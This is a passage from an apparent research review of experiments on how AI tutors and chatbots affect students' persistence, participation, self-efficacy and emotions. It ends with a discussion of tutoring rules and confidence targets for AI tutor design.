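The paper has passed peer review, and Grace Liu and colleagues presented it at the Conference on Language Modeling in October 2026, according to Live Science's *10 minutes is all it takes*. The closest thing to a replication is a community project, *Persistence Study Results*, which uses the same fraction problems. It reports skips separately from accuracy and adds optional bonus problems, which help show who continues when they don't have to. Before starting, half of the participants do a short exercise on learning from mistakes and planning how to handle problems that feel hard. Its author describes the project as a demonstration and asks readers not to treat it as evidence for or against the original findings.

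Other recent experiments measured time or learning rather than quitting, and their results are mixed. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay about it in a supervised room, with or without AI. The students then took tests alone. Those who had used AI scored higher, and a smaller advantage remained a week later. They had spent less of their time writing and more reading and looking for information, and they enjoyed the work more.

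This is good evidence that AI doesn't always weaken unaided performance. The students were learning a new topic that the chatbot could explain, whereas adults in the fraction experiments were practising a skill that their chatbot could perform for them. How students used the AI mattered here too. The advantage lasted among those who treated it as a tutor and faded among those who let it write for them, though students again chose how to use it. Since the assignment had a time limit, the experiment provides little evidence about who would have stopped early.

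Time spent is an unreliable sign of useful effort. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin tested people on a coding task. According to jenniferplusplus's *Reviewing "How AI Impacts Skill Formation"*, the groups with and without AI took about the same time (p = 0.391), but the AI group did worse on a quiz about what they had learned (p = 0.010). The people who spent longest, about 31 minutes, used AI for repeated debugging and scored only 24%. Those who delegated the work to AI took 19.5 minutes and scored 39%. Those who generated code and then worked to understand it took about 24 minutes and scored 86%, among the highest scores. Each of these subgroups is a small part of one experiment.

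*Faster Completion, Less Learning*, a June 2026 study of student work described in FutureEd's *From the Field*, also gives a hint about what happens outside experiments. It found changes only in problems that are easy to hand to an AI. The changes grew over nearly three years but disappeared when someone supervised the students. If AI had broadly worn down their persistence, some of the change should have remained under supervision. The pattern looks more like students choosing not to do work that a chatbot can do for them.

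## What happens to effort and participation in real courses?

The persistence experiments by Grace Liu and colleagues lasted about 15 minutes, and the adults in them faced no penalty for skipping. In a real course, students can get bored or fall behind over several weeks, and their grades depend on what they do. Several large trials in 2025 and 2026 followed students in these conditions. The researchers recorded clicks, messages and test scores in detail but seldom asked students how they felt.

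### The Maryland trial

The University of Maryland tested its AI study assistant before deciding whether to offer it to all 40,000 students. According to *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026), researchers randomly chose 15 of 30 instructors to add it to their courses in autumn 2025, and the other 15 taught without it. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* (Jing Liu, Sweet and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for 2,379 undergraduates.

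The assistant ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and drew on course materials the instructor selected. Instructors could switch it from direct instruction to a mode that guided students toward the answer, but only two had it in that mode at the end of the term. In most courses, it was therefore closer to an assistant that gives answers than to a tutor that guides students toward them.

Among sections of the same course, students with access got final grades 0.37 SD lower than students without it. They were also less active on the course website:

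- **Page views** fell by 0.37 SD.
- **Active days** fell by 0.51 SD.
- **Participation**, which includes discussion responses, assignment submissions and quizzes, fell by 0.90 SD.

Across all the courses, activity fell by similar amounts and grades fell by 0.29 SD, though the fall in grades was significant only at the 10% level. Jing Liu and colleagues also estimate that the grades of first-generation students (the first in their families to go to university) fell more than twice as much as those of other students.

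These effects are very large for a tool that few students used. Only about 15% of the students with access ever opened it, and about 40% of those had a single session. If the whole effect came from those users, and uptake was similar in the same-course sections, their grades would have had to fall by an average of about 2.5 SD (0.37 ÷ 0.15) and their participation by 6 SD (0.90 ÷ 0.15), neither of which is believable. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, argues that so little use should have had roughly no effect.

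So either the offer changed something besides students' use of the assistant, or the two groups of instructors differed by chance. Instructors might have answered fewer questions or set less online work once they knew a chatbot was available. There is some precedent for an effect through teachers in a 2026 trial described by FutureEd, *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*, in which students felt less motivated to learn when their teachers were given an AI assistant. Maryland students might also have taken the official chatbot as a sign that AI was welcome, and so used ChatGPT more.

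### Less effort, or effort somewhere else?

Some of the lost clicks would be harmless, since a student who asks the assistant for the exam date has no need to open the course page. Jing Liu and colleagues accept this but worry more about participation, because asking a chatbot about an assignment doesn't replace handing it in. The figures support their concern. Participation fell more than twice as far as page views, which should have fallen most if students had simply replaced web pages with the assistant. About 85% of the students never opened the assistant, so they can't have moved their effort there.

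Students could still have shifted their effort to a textbook, a study group or another chatbot, none of which the course website records. Lower grades make it less likely that they were working just as effectively elsewhere. But quizzes and assignments often count toward the grade, so the lower grades aren't fully independent evidence.

A raw count of participation also depends on the instructor. If one instructor sets ten online quizzes and another gives the same quizzes on paper, their students will have very different records for the same amount of work. The share of available activities that each student completed would be a better measure of effort. Even that would not quite measure persistence, since a student might miss a quiz because they gave up, forgot, or decided it carried too few marks to justify the work.

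The student survey also suggests that habits changed. In classes with the assistant, its users were more likely than non-users to report asking the instructor fewer questions and sending fewer messages. That might be a loss if talking with an instructor would have kept a struggling student going. But the assistant may not have caused the difference, because students who dislike approaching instructors may also be the ones who choose a chatbot.

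Other experiments suggest that using an AI tutor doesn't have to reduce students' effort. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, studied 334 university students preparing for an exam that rewarded good results. Some had only a textbook, some had to read by themselves before using an AI tutor, and others could use the tutor freely. The tutor improved learning without reducing students' reading effort. AEI's *AI works in education when it makes learning harder not easier* describes another trial, in which software adapted the order of problems to each student. Exam scores rose by 0.15 SD, and students spent more time on the work and made more attempts.

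### Why thirty instructors are few

The number of students makes the Maryland trial look more precise than it is. All the students in a class share an instructor, who decides how much online work to set and how strictly to mark. Because the researchers randomised instructors, the comparison is really between 15 instructors and 15 others. The chance error in the difference between two such groups is roughly:

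**standard error = s × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)**

Here *s* is the typical spread between instructors' average grades, and *n₁* and *n₂* are the numbers of instructors in the two groups. If *s* is 0.4 SD and each group has 15 instructors, the standard error is 0.4 × √(1/15 + 1/15), or about 0.15 SD, and chance alone could easily produce a gap of nearly 0.3 SD in either direction.

The 0.4 is invented, but the trial's own result implies a similar amount of error. An effect of 0.29 SD that is significant at the 10% level but not the 5% level has a standard error of about 0.15 to 0.18. The true effect on grades across all courses could therefore be anything from about zero to a loss of 0.6 SD. Matching instructors who teach the same course removes some differences between them but leaves fewer instructors to compare. Results for first-generation students are even less certain because those students are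 only part of each class.

*Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers* (Palmer, 2026) quotes Jennifer King Rice, the university's provost and a co-author of the study, as saying, "We don't have clear findings from the study." The university is still holding back the wider release. That seems reasonable, since the results are concerning but don't establish that the assistant made students try less.

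### Two years with Khanmigo in Tennessee

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) tested a tutor in sessions that pupils had to attend, whereas students in Maryland could ignore the assistant completely. In each of 18 Tennessee middle schools, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades to use Khan Academy, a website with lessons and exercises, during daily remedial mathematics. Its guarded tutor, Khanmigo, was available in a chat window. The other grades kept their usual remedial sessions, often with other practice software.

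Over two years, the programme raised mathematics scores by 0.06 SD per school year, and by 0.08 SD in the second year alone. These are intent-to-treat effects, so they include pupils who had improved enough to leave the remedial sessions. The estimate for a full second year of participation is 0.14 SD, which Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, prefers to emphasise in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*. These estimates are for the whole programme, and the gain per hour was close to what earlier research found for Khan Academy without AI, so the practice could explain all of the gain.

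Pupils rarely consulted Khanmigo. Oreopoulos and Low matched messages to exercises for 563 pupils in the second year. Of these pupils, 96% tried the tutor at least once, but the median pupil messaged it on only a third of practice days and in 17% of exercise sessions that included a mistake. When pupils did write, 39% of their messages were bare answers to Khanmigo's questions and 24% were clicks on suggested prompts. Only 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. The rest were off-task or minimal replies such as "idk" and requests for the answer.

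### What help avoidance says about motivation

Help avoidance means not asking for help that is needed and available. Asking takes effort now, while the benefit comes later, if at all. Pupils who habitually move straight to the next problem may also not think to stop and ask. Khan Academy's leaders noticed that pupils struggled to put their questions into words, which is hardest for those who don't know what they have misunderstood.

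In January 2026, Khan Academy made Khanmigo easier to reach by having it open by default, but Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often pupils wrote to it. Khan Academy has since redesigned the tutor to take part throughout practice.

Oreopoulos and Low attribute the limited dialogue less to a defect in the tutor than to a lack of interest in learning, but their data can't establish that. A pupil might ignore Khanmigo because she can see her own mistake, because a teacher is in the room with a group of only four to eight pupils, or because she finds its questions slow. The researchers measured neither interest nor self-efficacy, so it is impossible to tell from the logs whether a pupil was bored or thought that asking would be useless.

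A student who doesn't message the tutor after a mistake may even be persisting. If Ines got an equation wrong, closed the chat window and tried again on her own, she would be counted as having made a mistake without using the tutor, just as she would if she had given up. Messages to the tutor are equally ambiguous, since a request for help can be an attempt to keep going or to avoid the work. One pupil in the trial asked for the answer, saying there was no point in redoing a question they had already got wrong.

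The exercise logs might be more informative than the messages. In the second year, the average pupil had 178 exercise sessions but submitted only 128 exercises. The other sessions were probably a mix of fresh starts after a mistake, exercises interrupted by the end of a lesson, and exercises the pupil abandoned. Separating these would give a rough measure of persistence, but it wouldn't show the tutor's effect, because the comparison grades didn't use Khan Academy and so have no matching logs.

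Low use is common with educational software. LA School Report describes another trial of an AI tutor in which pupils averaged two minutes a week in one district and five in another, although schools expected two 30-minute sessions. Barshay reports a more hopeful case, a mathematics tutor called Goblins that 6,000 Arizona pupils could use. Half of them solved at least two problems a week, perhaps because they could talk to a cartoon version of their teacher. But only 6% used it for half an hour a week, so whether Goblins engaged pupils depends heavily on how much use counts as engagement.

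### Enthusiasm in Sierra Leone

Uptake was much higher in Sierra Leone, where teachers built their lessons around the AI. *Teaching with Gemini* (Google's LearnLM Team and Fab AI, 2026) reports a trial with 1,763 students in 48 junior secondary classrooms. Half the classrooms used Guided Learning, a guarded-tutor feature of Google's Gemini, in half their mathematics lessons for eight weeks. The teacher introduced the topic and wrote starting prompts, students worked in pairs on a shared device, and then the class discussed what they had learned.

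Test scores rose by 0.258 SD (95% range 0.03 to 0.49). About 69% of students in the Gemini classrooms reached the requested 12 hours of use. That figure mostly reflects how many lessons teachers held and how many students attended, so it can't be compared with the 17% in Tennessee, where pupils chose whether to use the tutor after a mistake.

By volume, 5.0% of the conversations were mainly attempts to get direct answers. The researchers gave longer conversations more weight, so a pair who asked for an answer and left would barely affect the total. The share fell from 25% in the first week to 10% in the second, and was no more than about 6% in any later week. Students may have come to prefer working things out, but they may also have learned that Guided Learning seldom gave answers, or followed the prompts their teachers had written.

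After the trial, the researchers held four focus groups with four or five teachers each. Teachers from every school described students' excitement, and some said students rushed to class or asked for more time with Gemini. One recalled students saying, "We want to go and play with the lab."

These accounts are useful, but they don't measure students' attitudes toward mathematics. Teachers more easily notice a child who runs to the computer room than one who quietly dreads going. Students can also want to use a tablet without liking algebra, especially in schools where devices are scarce, and they might well have been just as excited about tablets without AI. The focus groups included only teachers whose classes had used Gemini, many of whom found it useful for preparing lessons and wanted to keep it.

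Excitement wasn't clearly linked to learning either. The gain came from grade 8, while grade 7 classrooms with Gemini scored slightly lower (−0.08 SD) than those without it.

Attendance at the final test is weak but more direct evidence. Among students who took the first test, 93.3% of those in the Gemini classrooms also took the last one, compared with 90.7% of those in the other classrooms. The difference was statistically significant after adjusting for students' characteristics. The lessons may have kept a few more children coming to school. Comparing attendance on days with and without Gemini would provide better evidence.

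### What the large trials measured

A trial that includes a student survey may still provide little evidence about attitudes. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team and Eedi, 2025) reports a trial with 165 pupils in five UK schools. LearnLM, a Google model adapted for teaching, drafted messages to pupils, and expert tutors checked each one. After help from LearnLM, pupils solved 66.2% of first questions on the next topic, compared with 60.7% after help from human tutors alone. Only 27 pupils answered the survey afterwards. They rated interactive tutoring, whether human or AI-supported, 3.9 out of 5 for helpfulness and written hints 3.6, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

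The LearnLM Team describes the tutoring as enjoyable for pupils, but a rating of helpfulness doesn't measure enjoyment. The tutors' experience was more mixed. In 44% of the drafts they changed, they adjusted the pace to avoid exasperating the pupil. One tutor said pupils often got frustrated by the questions and then "lost complete interest".

The table compares the outcomes of these and other large trials, including *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, in which Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues tested mastery rules with more than 6,000 pupils. "No" means the researchers did not collect that measure from students. A dash means the main results do not include it, although a survey may have contained a relevant question.

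| Trial | Students | Self-efficacy | Attitude toward the subject | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jing Liu and colleagues, Maryland | 2,379 | – | – | Not directly: activity on the course site |
| Oreopoulos and Low, Tennessee | About 2,500 | No | No | Not directly: practice and message logs |
| LearnLM Team and Fab AI, Sierra Leone | 1,763 | No | No: teachers' accounts only | Not directly: chat logs and attendance |
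| LearnLM Team and Eedi, UK | 165 | – | –: helpfulness of the support only | – |
| Oreopoulos and colleagues, mastery rules | Over 6,000 | – | – | – |
| Bastani and colleagues, Turkey | Nearly 1,000 | Partly: ratings of own learning and exam performance | – | – |
| Fischer and colleagues, exam preparation | 334 | – | – | Not directly: reading effort |

None of the seven studies has a clear measure of self-efficacy, attitude toward the subject or persistence among its main results. The UK trial is small compared with the others, but it is one of the few to test AI tutoring in ordinary classrooms.

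Some other trials did measure students' feelings. Kestin, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, recorded Harvard students' perceptions of physics lessons as well as their learning. *Interact More, Learn More?*, a paper presented at a conference in April 2026, comes closer to what the table lacks, with a randomised trial in an introductory marketing course that measured interest in the course, self-efficacy and academic performance. Students with an AI tutor didn't differ significantly from students with conventional teaching on any of these measures. *AI Tutors in Higher Education* describes a similar field experiment, possibly the same one, that also measured engagement.

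A null result from a randomised trial in one course can't rule out a modest effect, but it is a reason for caution about the large average gain in self-efficacy that Ren, Stephens and Lee found.

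## Which tutor behaviours cause these effects, and in which students?

A trial of a whole tutor can show that students changed, but not which part of the tutor caused the change. Khanmigo, for example, combines hints, encouragement, a refusal to give answers and a chat window in which pupils have to start the conversation. To find the cause, researchers have to vary one behaviour, keep the rest the same and measure feelings as well as scores, but few have done all three.

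### How much help, and how soon

Help can protect a student's self-efficacy by preventing a run of failures that would make her doubt herself, but it can also weaken it by taking away successes she would have credited to herself. Suppose Ines is stuck on 3(x − 2) = 12. If a tutor tells her to divide both sides by three, she saves time but doesn't find out whether she would have thought of that step herself. If the tutor says nothing, she may think of it, or she may spend ten minutes on wrong approaches and decide that she is no good at algebra.

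In 2007, researchers working with Cognitive Tutor, the rule-based system from the 1990s, named this choice between giving and withholding information the "assistance dilemma". They regarded their own experiments as partial answers and called for research into when each choice works better. They were mainly concerned with learning, but the amount of help that teaches best may not be the amount that feels best. In the experiment by Cao and colleagues, people who got hints first felt more encouraged but learned less than people who got the answer straight away.

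*AI Assistants Overassist* (Teo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with people as teachers of code debugging, mathematics and brain teasers. The models stepped in earlier and more often, and tended to give complete solutions where people gave targeted hints. Giving complete solutions could reduce persistence. In Grace Liu and colleagues' second experiment, people who used the AI for answers skipped more problems than those who used it for hints. But they had chosen how to use the AI, so the answers may not have caused the difference.

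Another way to help is to make the problems easier. Brenda Jansen and colleagues tested this in 2013 with 207 children in grades 3 to 6. Three groups used an arithmetic program that adjusted its problems to give each child a preset success rate, and a fourth group didn't use it. The children with higher success rates attempted more problems, and their arithmetic improved more. But after six weeks, mathematics anxiety and children's sense of their own competence had improved equally in all four groups. This casts some doubt on the idea that a tutor can build confidence just by arranging more correct answers, and it fits Bandura's remark that easy successes add little.

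### Help on request or at set points

Self-determination theory suggests that students who decide when to get help should feel more autonomous. But they can also use a help button to avoid every difficulty. Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani studied this in a 12-week chess-training experiment. Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*, reports that the 216 participants belonged to chess clubs and had trained for at least a year, and that about half were 18 or younger.

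Participants played training games against a chess engine set to their level. According to the project's website, *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, everyone got an alert when a position contained an important opportunity. The alert didn't reveal the best move, but after playing, participants learned whether they had found it. The two randomly assigned groups differed only in that one also had a button that revealed the best move.

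One of the researchers reports in INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* that players with the button improved by 30%, and players without it by 64%. Players with the button also completed 24% fewer training games, and many said that pressing it reduced their sense of accomplishment and made training less rewarding. They still went from pressing it about five times a game in the first week to 11 times in the last. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the difference in performance remained weeks after the training ended.

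The drop in games is unusually good evidence about persistence because it comes from months of practice by people who wanted to improve. But playing fewer games can explain only part of the difference in learning. If improvement is proportional to the number of games, playing 24% fewer would have reduced a 64% gain to about 49%, still well above 30%.

In interviews, players said they knew that overusing the button was bad for their progress. One, quoted by Knowledge at Wharton, did not expect it to help in later games against people. This could be hindsight, but their answers to another question support the claim. Asked which kind of training they would choose in future, 40% of the players with the button picked "no tips", the most popular answer, although how often they pressed the button would have suggested that they wanted tips. Glessmer interprets their choice as a wish to avoid the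 temptation.

The experiment is weaker evidence about control in general, because the button changed who decided when help came and also added more help of a different kind. Players without it never saw the best move before making their own. A button that gave hints instead of the best move might have done no harm. A third group, in which the program controlled when players saw the best move, would help separate the effect of control from the effect of getting answers.

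Fischer and colleagues came closer to varying only when students could use the chatbot. In their 25-minute study session on an economics text, students who had the chatbot throughout scored 0.21 SD higher on the test than students who had to read alone for the first ten minutes (p = 0.066). The researchers had predicted the opposite.

The timing of chatbot access had no clear effect on how students felt. After the test, students in both chatbot groups estimated their own scores about 0.2 SD higher than students without the chatbot did. Their enjoyment of the preparation was also higher, by 0.31 SD with delayed access and 0.20 SD with free access. Only the delayed-access gain in enjoyment was statistically significant, but the two chatbot groups didn't differ significantly from each other (p = 0.39).

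The chess and economics results can both be right. The economics students didn't know the test questions in advance, so they couldn't ask the chatbot for the answers, and 25 minutes may be too short for a bad habit to form.

A third experiment varied whether the student or the system chose the kind of help. Dai, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *How Students Use AI Feedback Matters*, randomly assigned students at a Chinese high school to different versions of an AI feedback service for physics. Students handed in problems they had found difficult and got feedback on paper the next day. One group had to say what they wanted, such as a hint or an explanation of a concept, while the system chose for another group.

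After five weeks, students who had to specify their requests rated their autonomy 0.27 SD lower than students without the service. The difference was close to zero (−0.04 SD) when the system chose for them. Autonomy here means the ability to take charge of one's own learning, which is broader than the sense of ownership in Ryan and Deci's theory.

Surprisingly, students who had more choice felt less in charge. Perhaps having to name what they needed showed them how hard that was, a difficulty that pupils using Khanmigo also had. However, only about half of each group used the service at all, and those who did made about nine requests in five weeks. That is very little use to produce a drop of this size, so the study needs repeating.

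A tutor can also offer help without being asked. TUM's *Should AI Ask First?* (2026) explains that many learners underuse help and don't know when it would be useful. *Exploring Visual Access and Proactive AI Tutoring for Handwritten Mathematics* (2026) tested a tutor that could watch students' written work and step in unasked. Students who received such help rated it as supportive, not intrusive. The paper also cites an experiment in which learners interacted more with a mentor that took the initiative, but felt more choice and control with one that waited. Knowledge gains didn't differ significantly. Reaching students who never ask may therefore mean giving them somewhat less autonomy.

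### What happens after a mistake

According to Bandura's theory, failure lowers self-efficacy unless the learner goes on to overcome it, so what happens just after a mistake should matter a lot. Oreopoulos and colleagues studied this with more than 6,000 pupils at 20 middle schools in and around Chattanooga, Tennessee. The pupils spent one mathematics lesson on a practice program and took a short test about a week later.

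The researchers separately randomised which of two topics a pupil practised, whether the pupil had a guarded AI tutor or only the ordinary program, and whether the pupil had to follow a mastery rule of three correct answers in a row before moving on. After a mistake, the ordinary program displayed a worked solution, while the AI tutor usually led the pupil through the solution step by step. The tutor sometimes also offered a hint before the first attempt.

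Without AI, the mastery rule made pupils complete 4.6 more questions in the first exercise and raised the share who got three in a row right by 29 percentage points. But it added only 1.2 correct answers, roughly one for every four extra questions, and had no detectable effect on the later test. The extra practice doesn't count as persistence either, because pupils weren't free to move on.

Under the mastery rule, the AI tutor slowed pupils down, and they completed nearly three fewer questions in the first exercise than pupils without it. But after a mistake, they were 8.5 percentage points more likely to get the next question right. They also needed about one fewer attempt to return to a correct answer, although this took them almost three minutes longer. On the later test, 40.2% of them solved the question matching that exercise, compared with 37.0% of pupils under the same rule without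 AI (p = 0.065).

The recovery figures are less reliable than the test result because they compare what happened after mistakes, and the tutor also affected which pupils made mistakes and when. Oreopoulos and colleagues therefore use these figures to explain how the tutor might work, and use the later test to judge whether it does.

They didn't measure feelings, and the theory allows for more than one outcome. Fewer failures in a row should protect a pupil's self-efficacy, but a pupil led through every step may credit the tutor for the success. Slow progress could also be boring. The experiment by Asher and colleagues gives some reason for optimism, since people who corrected their errors with a guarded tutor reported less frustration than people who read explanations. Adding a few questions about confidence to the later test would have provided much better evidence from thousands of pupils,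 with almost no extra work.

### Praise for effort, strategy or talent

Praise may matter most when a student later fails. A child told that she succeeded because she is clever may conclude from her next failure that she isn't. Claudia Mueller and Carol Dweck tested this in 1998 in experiments with fifth-graders. After a first set of puzzles, they told some children that they must be smart and others that they must have worked hard. All the children then did badly on a much harder set. Afterwards, the children praised for intelligence were less willing to continue, enjoyed the puzzles less and did worse on a final set than the children praised for effort.

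The experiments used random assignment, so the results support a causal claim, but later researchers have had trouble reproducing them. Yue Li and Timothy Bates ran three studies with a total of 624 Chinese schoolchildren and found little or no sign that praise for intelligence harmed performance after a setback. The original effect may have been exaggerated, or it may depend on the children's culture or the exact wording of the praise. The effect is too uncertain for a designer to expect much from having a tutor call students "hard-working" instead of "clever".

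The effect may also depend on the child. In a 2014 experiment by Eddie Brummelman and colleagues, praise for personal qualities made children feel more ashamed when they then lost a game, especially children with low self-esteem. Self-esteem is a general opinion of oneself, so children with low self-esteem are not necessarily the ones who doubt that they can do algebra.

For an AI tutor, praise for strategy has a practical advantage over praise for effort. A chatbot can see that a student divided both sides by three before expanding the brackets and explain why that was a good idea, but it can't tell whether she worked hard. If she had copied the line from a friend, "great effort" would be false, and she would know it. However, the children in these experiments believed a person was praising them, and students sometimes discount the same words when they think a computer wrote them.

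### What older tutoring software showed about emotion

Long before chatbots, researchers recorded the emotions of students using rule-based tutors and similar programs. In studies of AutoTutor, which taught through typed conversation, Sidney D'Mello and Arthur Graesser found that students who were confused more often tended to learn more, while those who were bored more often tended to learn less. They argue that confusion helps when the student resolves it, but that a student who can't resolve it becomes frustrated and eventually bored.

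D'Mello, Graesser and colleagues later caused confusion on purpose. Two animated characters disagreed about a problem in scientific reasoning, and the student had to decide who was right. Students who were confused by the disagreement did better on later tests. The researchers controlled the disagreement, so this is stronger evidence than the earlier correlation. But they couldn't control who became confused, and the students who noticed the contradiction may have been more attentive.

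In *Better to Be Frustrated than Bored* (2010), Ryan Baker and colleagues compared boredom with frustration in three programs. Boredom lasted longer and was more strongly linked to poor learning. Bored students were also more likely to start "gaming the system", for example by guessing repeatedly or clicking through hints to reach the answer. These are correlations, and students who already find a subject pointless may both get bored and learn little.

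Later studies complicated both accounts. Zachary Pardos, Baker and colleagues compared a year of data from a mathematics program with pupils' scores on a state test. Frustration was associated with higher scores. Boredom on the main problems was associated with lower scores, but boredom during step-by-step help was associated with higher ones, perhaps because able pupils found the steps too easy. Shamya Karumbaiah, Baker and colleagues then found that several earlier studies had miscalculated how often one emotion follows another. When they reanalysed ten data sets correctly, the results didn't match D'Mello and Graesser's sequence from confusion to frustration to boredom.

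If emotions predict learning, a tutor that responds to them might teach better. D'Mello, Graesser and colleagues built a version of AutoTutor that detected boredom, confusion and frustration and responded with encouragement. It helped students who knew little about the topic, mostly in their second session, but not students who knew more. However, a tutor that comforts every confused student could interrupt confusion that would have helped some of them learn.

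### Which students are affected most?

Researchers can test whether a randomly assigned tool affects two kinds of student differently, but this takes far more data than showing that the tool has an effect on average. They can't randomly assign the traits that distinguish those students, such as low confidence or a love of chess.

In Dai and colleagues' study, self-reported autonomy among students who had to specify their requests fell by 0.38 SD in the third with the lowest prior attainment, which was statistically significant, and by 0.12 SD in the top third, which wasn't. These results don't show that the service harmed only weaker students. The difference between the two effects is 0.27 SD, with a standard error of about 0.24 SD (the square root of 0.163² + 0.179²), so it could easily be due to chance.

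The pattern was reversed in their earlier experiment. Students received review problems based on their mistakes, with either AI hints and workbook answers or the answers alone. Top students' self-reported ability to manage their own learning fell by 0.48 SD with the hints and by 0.97 SD without them. The effects of the two versions didn't differ significantly, so the cause may have been the review programme itself rather than AI. Each group had only 12 to 15 top students.

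Other results on prior attainment concern learning. *Improving Hybrid Human-AI Tutoring by Differentiating Human Tutor Roles* (2026) studied human tutors who worked alongside tutoring software, either stepping in unasked or waiting. Stepping in seemed to help students more the further they were below the middle of their year group, but the trend wasn't significant (p = 0.247). In the chess experiment, advanced players overused the button just as beginners did.

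Motivation may matter more than skill. The button reduced learning less among chess players who had spent more hours a week on the game before the experiment, though they still learned less than similar players without it. In Fischer and colleagues' experiment, the chatbot raised scores by 0.50 SD among students who cared relatively little about avoiding boredom, and by almost nothing among the rest. The researchers treat this result as only suggestive because they tested several traits with few students in each group. Both results fit the idea that help on demand suits people who can tolerate some tedium.

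Cen and colleagues provide the most direct test of whether tutoring software helps students with low initial self-efficacy more than others. Ninth-graders practised one graphing topic with the software and another on paper. They learned more from the software on average, but its advantage over paper was not significantly larger for pupils with lower initial self-efficacy (p = 0.68). These pupils improved more than their classmates in both formats, perhaps because they had more room to improve.

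Among pupils with low self-efficacy, those who liked the software learned more from it than those who didn't. When they worked on paper, however, those who disliked the format learned more. Cen and colleagues suggest that these pupils may have tried harder or asked a teacher for help. Only 54 of the 97 pupils had complete enough data, and opinions of each format were collected after the tests, so the finding needs further testing before it is used to decide which pupils should get which tool.

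Mathematics anxiety could make an AI tutor more helpful to a student or more risky. Anxious students have more to gain from making mistakes in private, but they also have a stronger reason to let a chatbot do the work, because that ends the unpleasant feeling at once. If they always do so, they never have the experience of coping that might reduce their fear. If a survey showed that anxious students rely more on AI, anxiety might be causing the reliance, reliance might be leaving students unprepared and therefore anxious, or weak skills might be causing both. A better test would randomly assign anxious and calm students to receive either hints or answers, then measure their anxiety later, during work without AI.

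Evidence on gender is also mostly correlational. PsyPost reports on a survey of college students in which thoughtless use of AI was associated with lower self-efficacy, more strongly among women. The researchers surveyed students only once, so they couldn't have observed the "steeper declines" the article refers to. The link may be stronger among women because those with little confidence are more likely than similar men to turn to AI, or more willing to admit that they use it thoughtlessly.

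Experiments that predate AI chatbots provide somewhat better evidence. Ivon Arroyo, Beverly Woolf and colleagues added animated companions that responded to students' emotions and emphasised effort to a mathematics program for high-school students. Girls who worked with a companion tended to be less frustrated and more confident, while boys benefited little. The companions looked like fellow students and gave scripted messages, so the result may not apply to a chatbot that has no face and writes a new reply each time.

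## How could these effects be written as targets for an AI tutor?

An alignment target for an AI tutor could concern what the tutor writes ("Encourage the student"), what the student believes ("Ines should know how good she is at algebra"), or what the student does later ("Ines should keep trying when the chatbot is gone"). A developer who checks only the first may never find out whether the tutor meets the other two.

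### Three levels of target

The first level is the tutor's behaviour. A rule might forbid giving the answer before the student has made an attempt, or allow praise only for something the student actually did. Anyone with a transcript can check whether the tutor followed such a rule. In *Claude's Constitution*, a description of how the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) argue that clear rules make a model's behaviour easier to predict and violations easy to spot. They also warn that rules fail to anticipate every situation. For example, a student who has been stuck for twenty minutes but has typed nothing may need to see the answer.

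A tutor can also follow its rules without producing the intended effect. In the Turkish experiment, GPT Tutor withheld solutions, but its users still overestimated how well they had done on the exam.

The second level is the student's state. A developer might aim for accurate self-efficacy, or for no rise in mathematics anxiety. The tutor can then give one student more reassurance and another harder problems. But a state is harder to observe than a message, and a change such as a fall in anxiety can have several causes.

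The third level is later outcomes, such as whether Ines keeps trying without AI or chooses mathematics again. These are closest to what her parents and teachers want, but they take the longest to appear and are the hardest to attribute to the tutor. If Ines drops mathematics at sixteen, the cause could be the tutor, a dull teacher or a timetable clash with art. Her decision also comes far too late for a developer to use it to work out which reply to change.

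| Level | Example | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutor's behaviour | No answer before an attempt | Easy to check in a transcript | May not have the intended effect |
| Student's state | Accurate self-efficacy | Allows for differences between students | Relies on indirect measures |
| Later outcome | Keeps trying without AI | Closest to what matters | Slow, with many other causes |

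A sensible developer would use all three. Behavioural rules can guide the tutor from day to day, and later outcomes show whether those rules worked. For example, if students who get hints first persist no longer than students who get answers, the rule of giving hints first needs some other justification.

### Accurate confidence

"More confidence" is a poor target because a tutor can meet it without helping the student. Ines estimated her chance of solving each of ten equations at 0.8 on average, and she solved five. If a tutor's praise raised her average estimate to 0.9 and she still solved five, the tutor would meet the target, but her overconfidence would grow from 0.3 to 0.4. She uses her estimate to decide how much to revise and whether to ask for help, so the error could lower her marks.

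If Ines expects to solve eight equations out of ten but solves about five, a tutor can make her confidence accurate by teaching her enough algebra to solve eight or by showing her that she solves about five. The first is clearly better, but both would score the same on a measure of accuracy. A student who expects to fail every problem and does so would also score as perfectly accurate. The tutor should therefore have a target for learning as well as one for accurate confidence.

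The main objection is that a little overconfidence may be useful. Bandura later argued that self-efficacy judgements are probably most helpful when they slightly exceed what a person can currently do. Someone who knew her exact chance of solving a hard problem might never start it, and so never improve.

But Jeffrey Vancouver and Laura Kendall followed students through a series of exams and found that when a student's self-efficacy was higher than usual, she planned less study time and did worse. John Dunlosky and Katherine Rawson found that students who overestimated how well they had learned definitions remembered fewer of them later, apparently because they had stopped practising too early. These findings are compatible with Bandura's argument, because overconfidence could help a student decide to start studying but also lead her to stop too early.

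A reasonable compromise is to tolerate slightly more overconfidence than underconfidence, though tolerating overconfidence is different from producing it. Askell and colleagues want Claude to avoid even white lies, and a tutor held to that standard couldn't tell Ines that she has a 0.7 chance when its estimate is 0.6. It could truthfully tell her that students with her record often solve such problems on a second attempt.

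### Enjoyment and persistence

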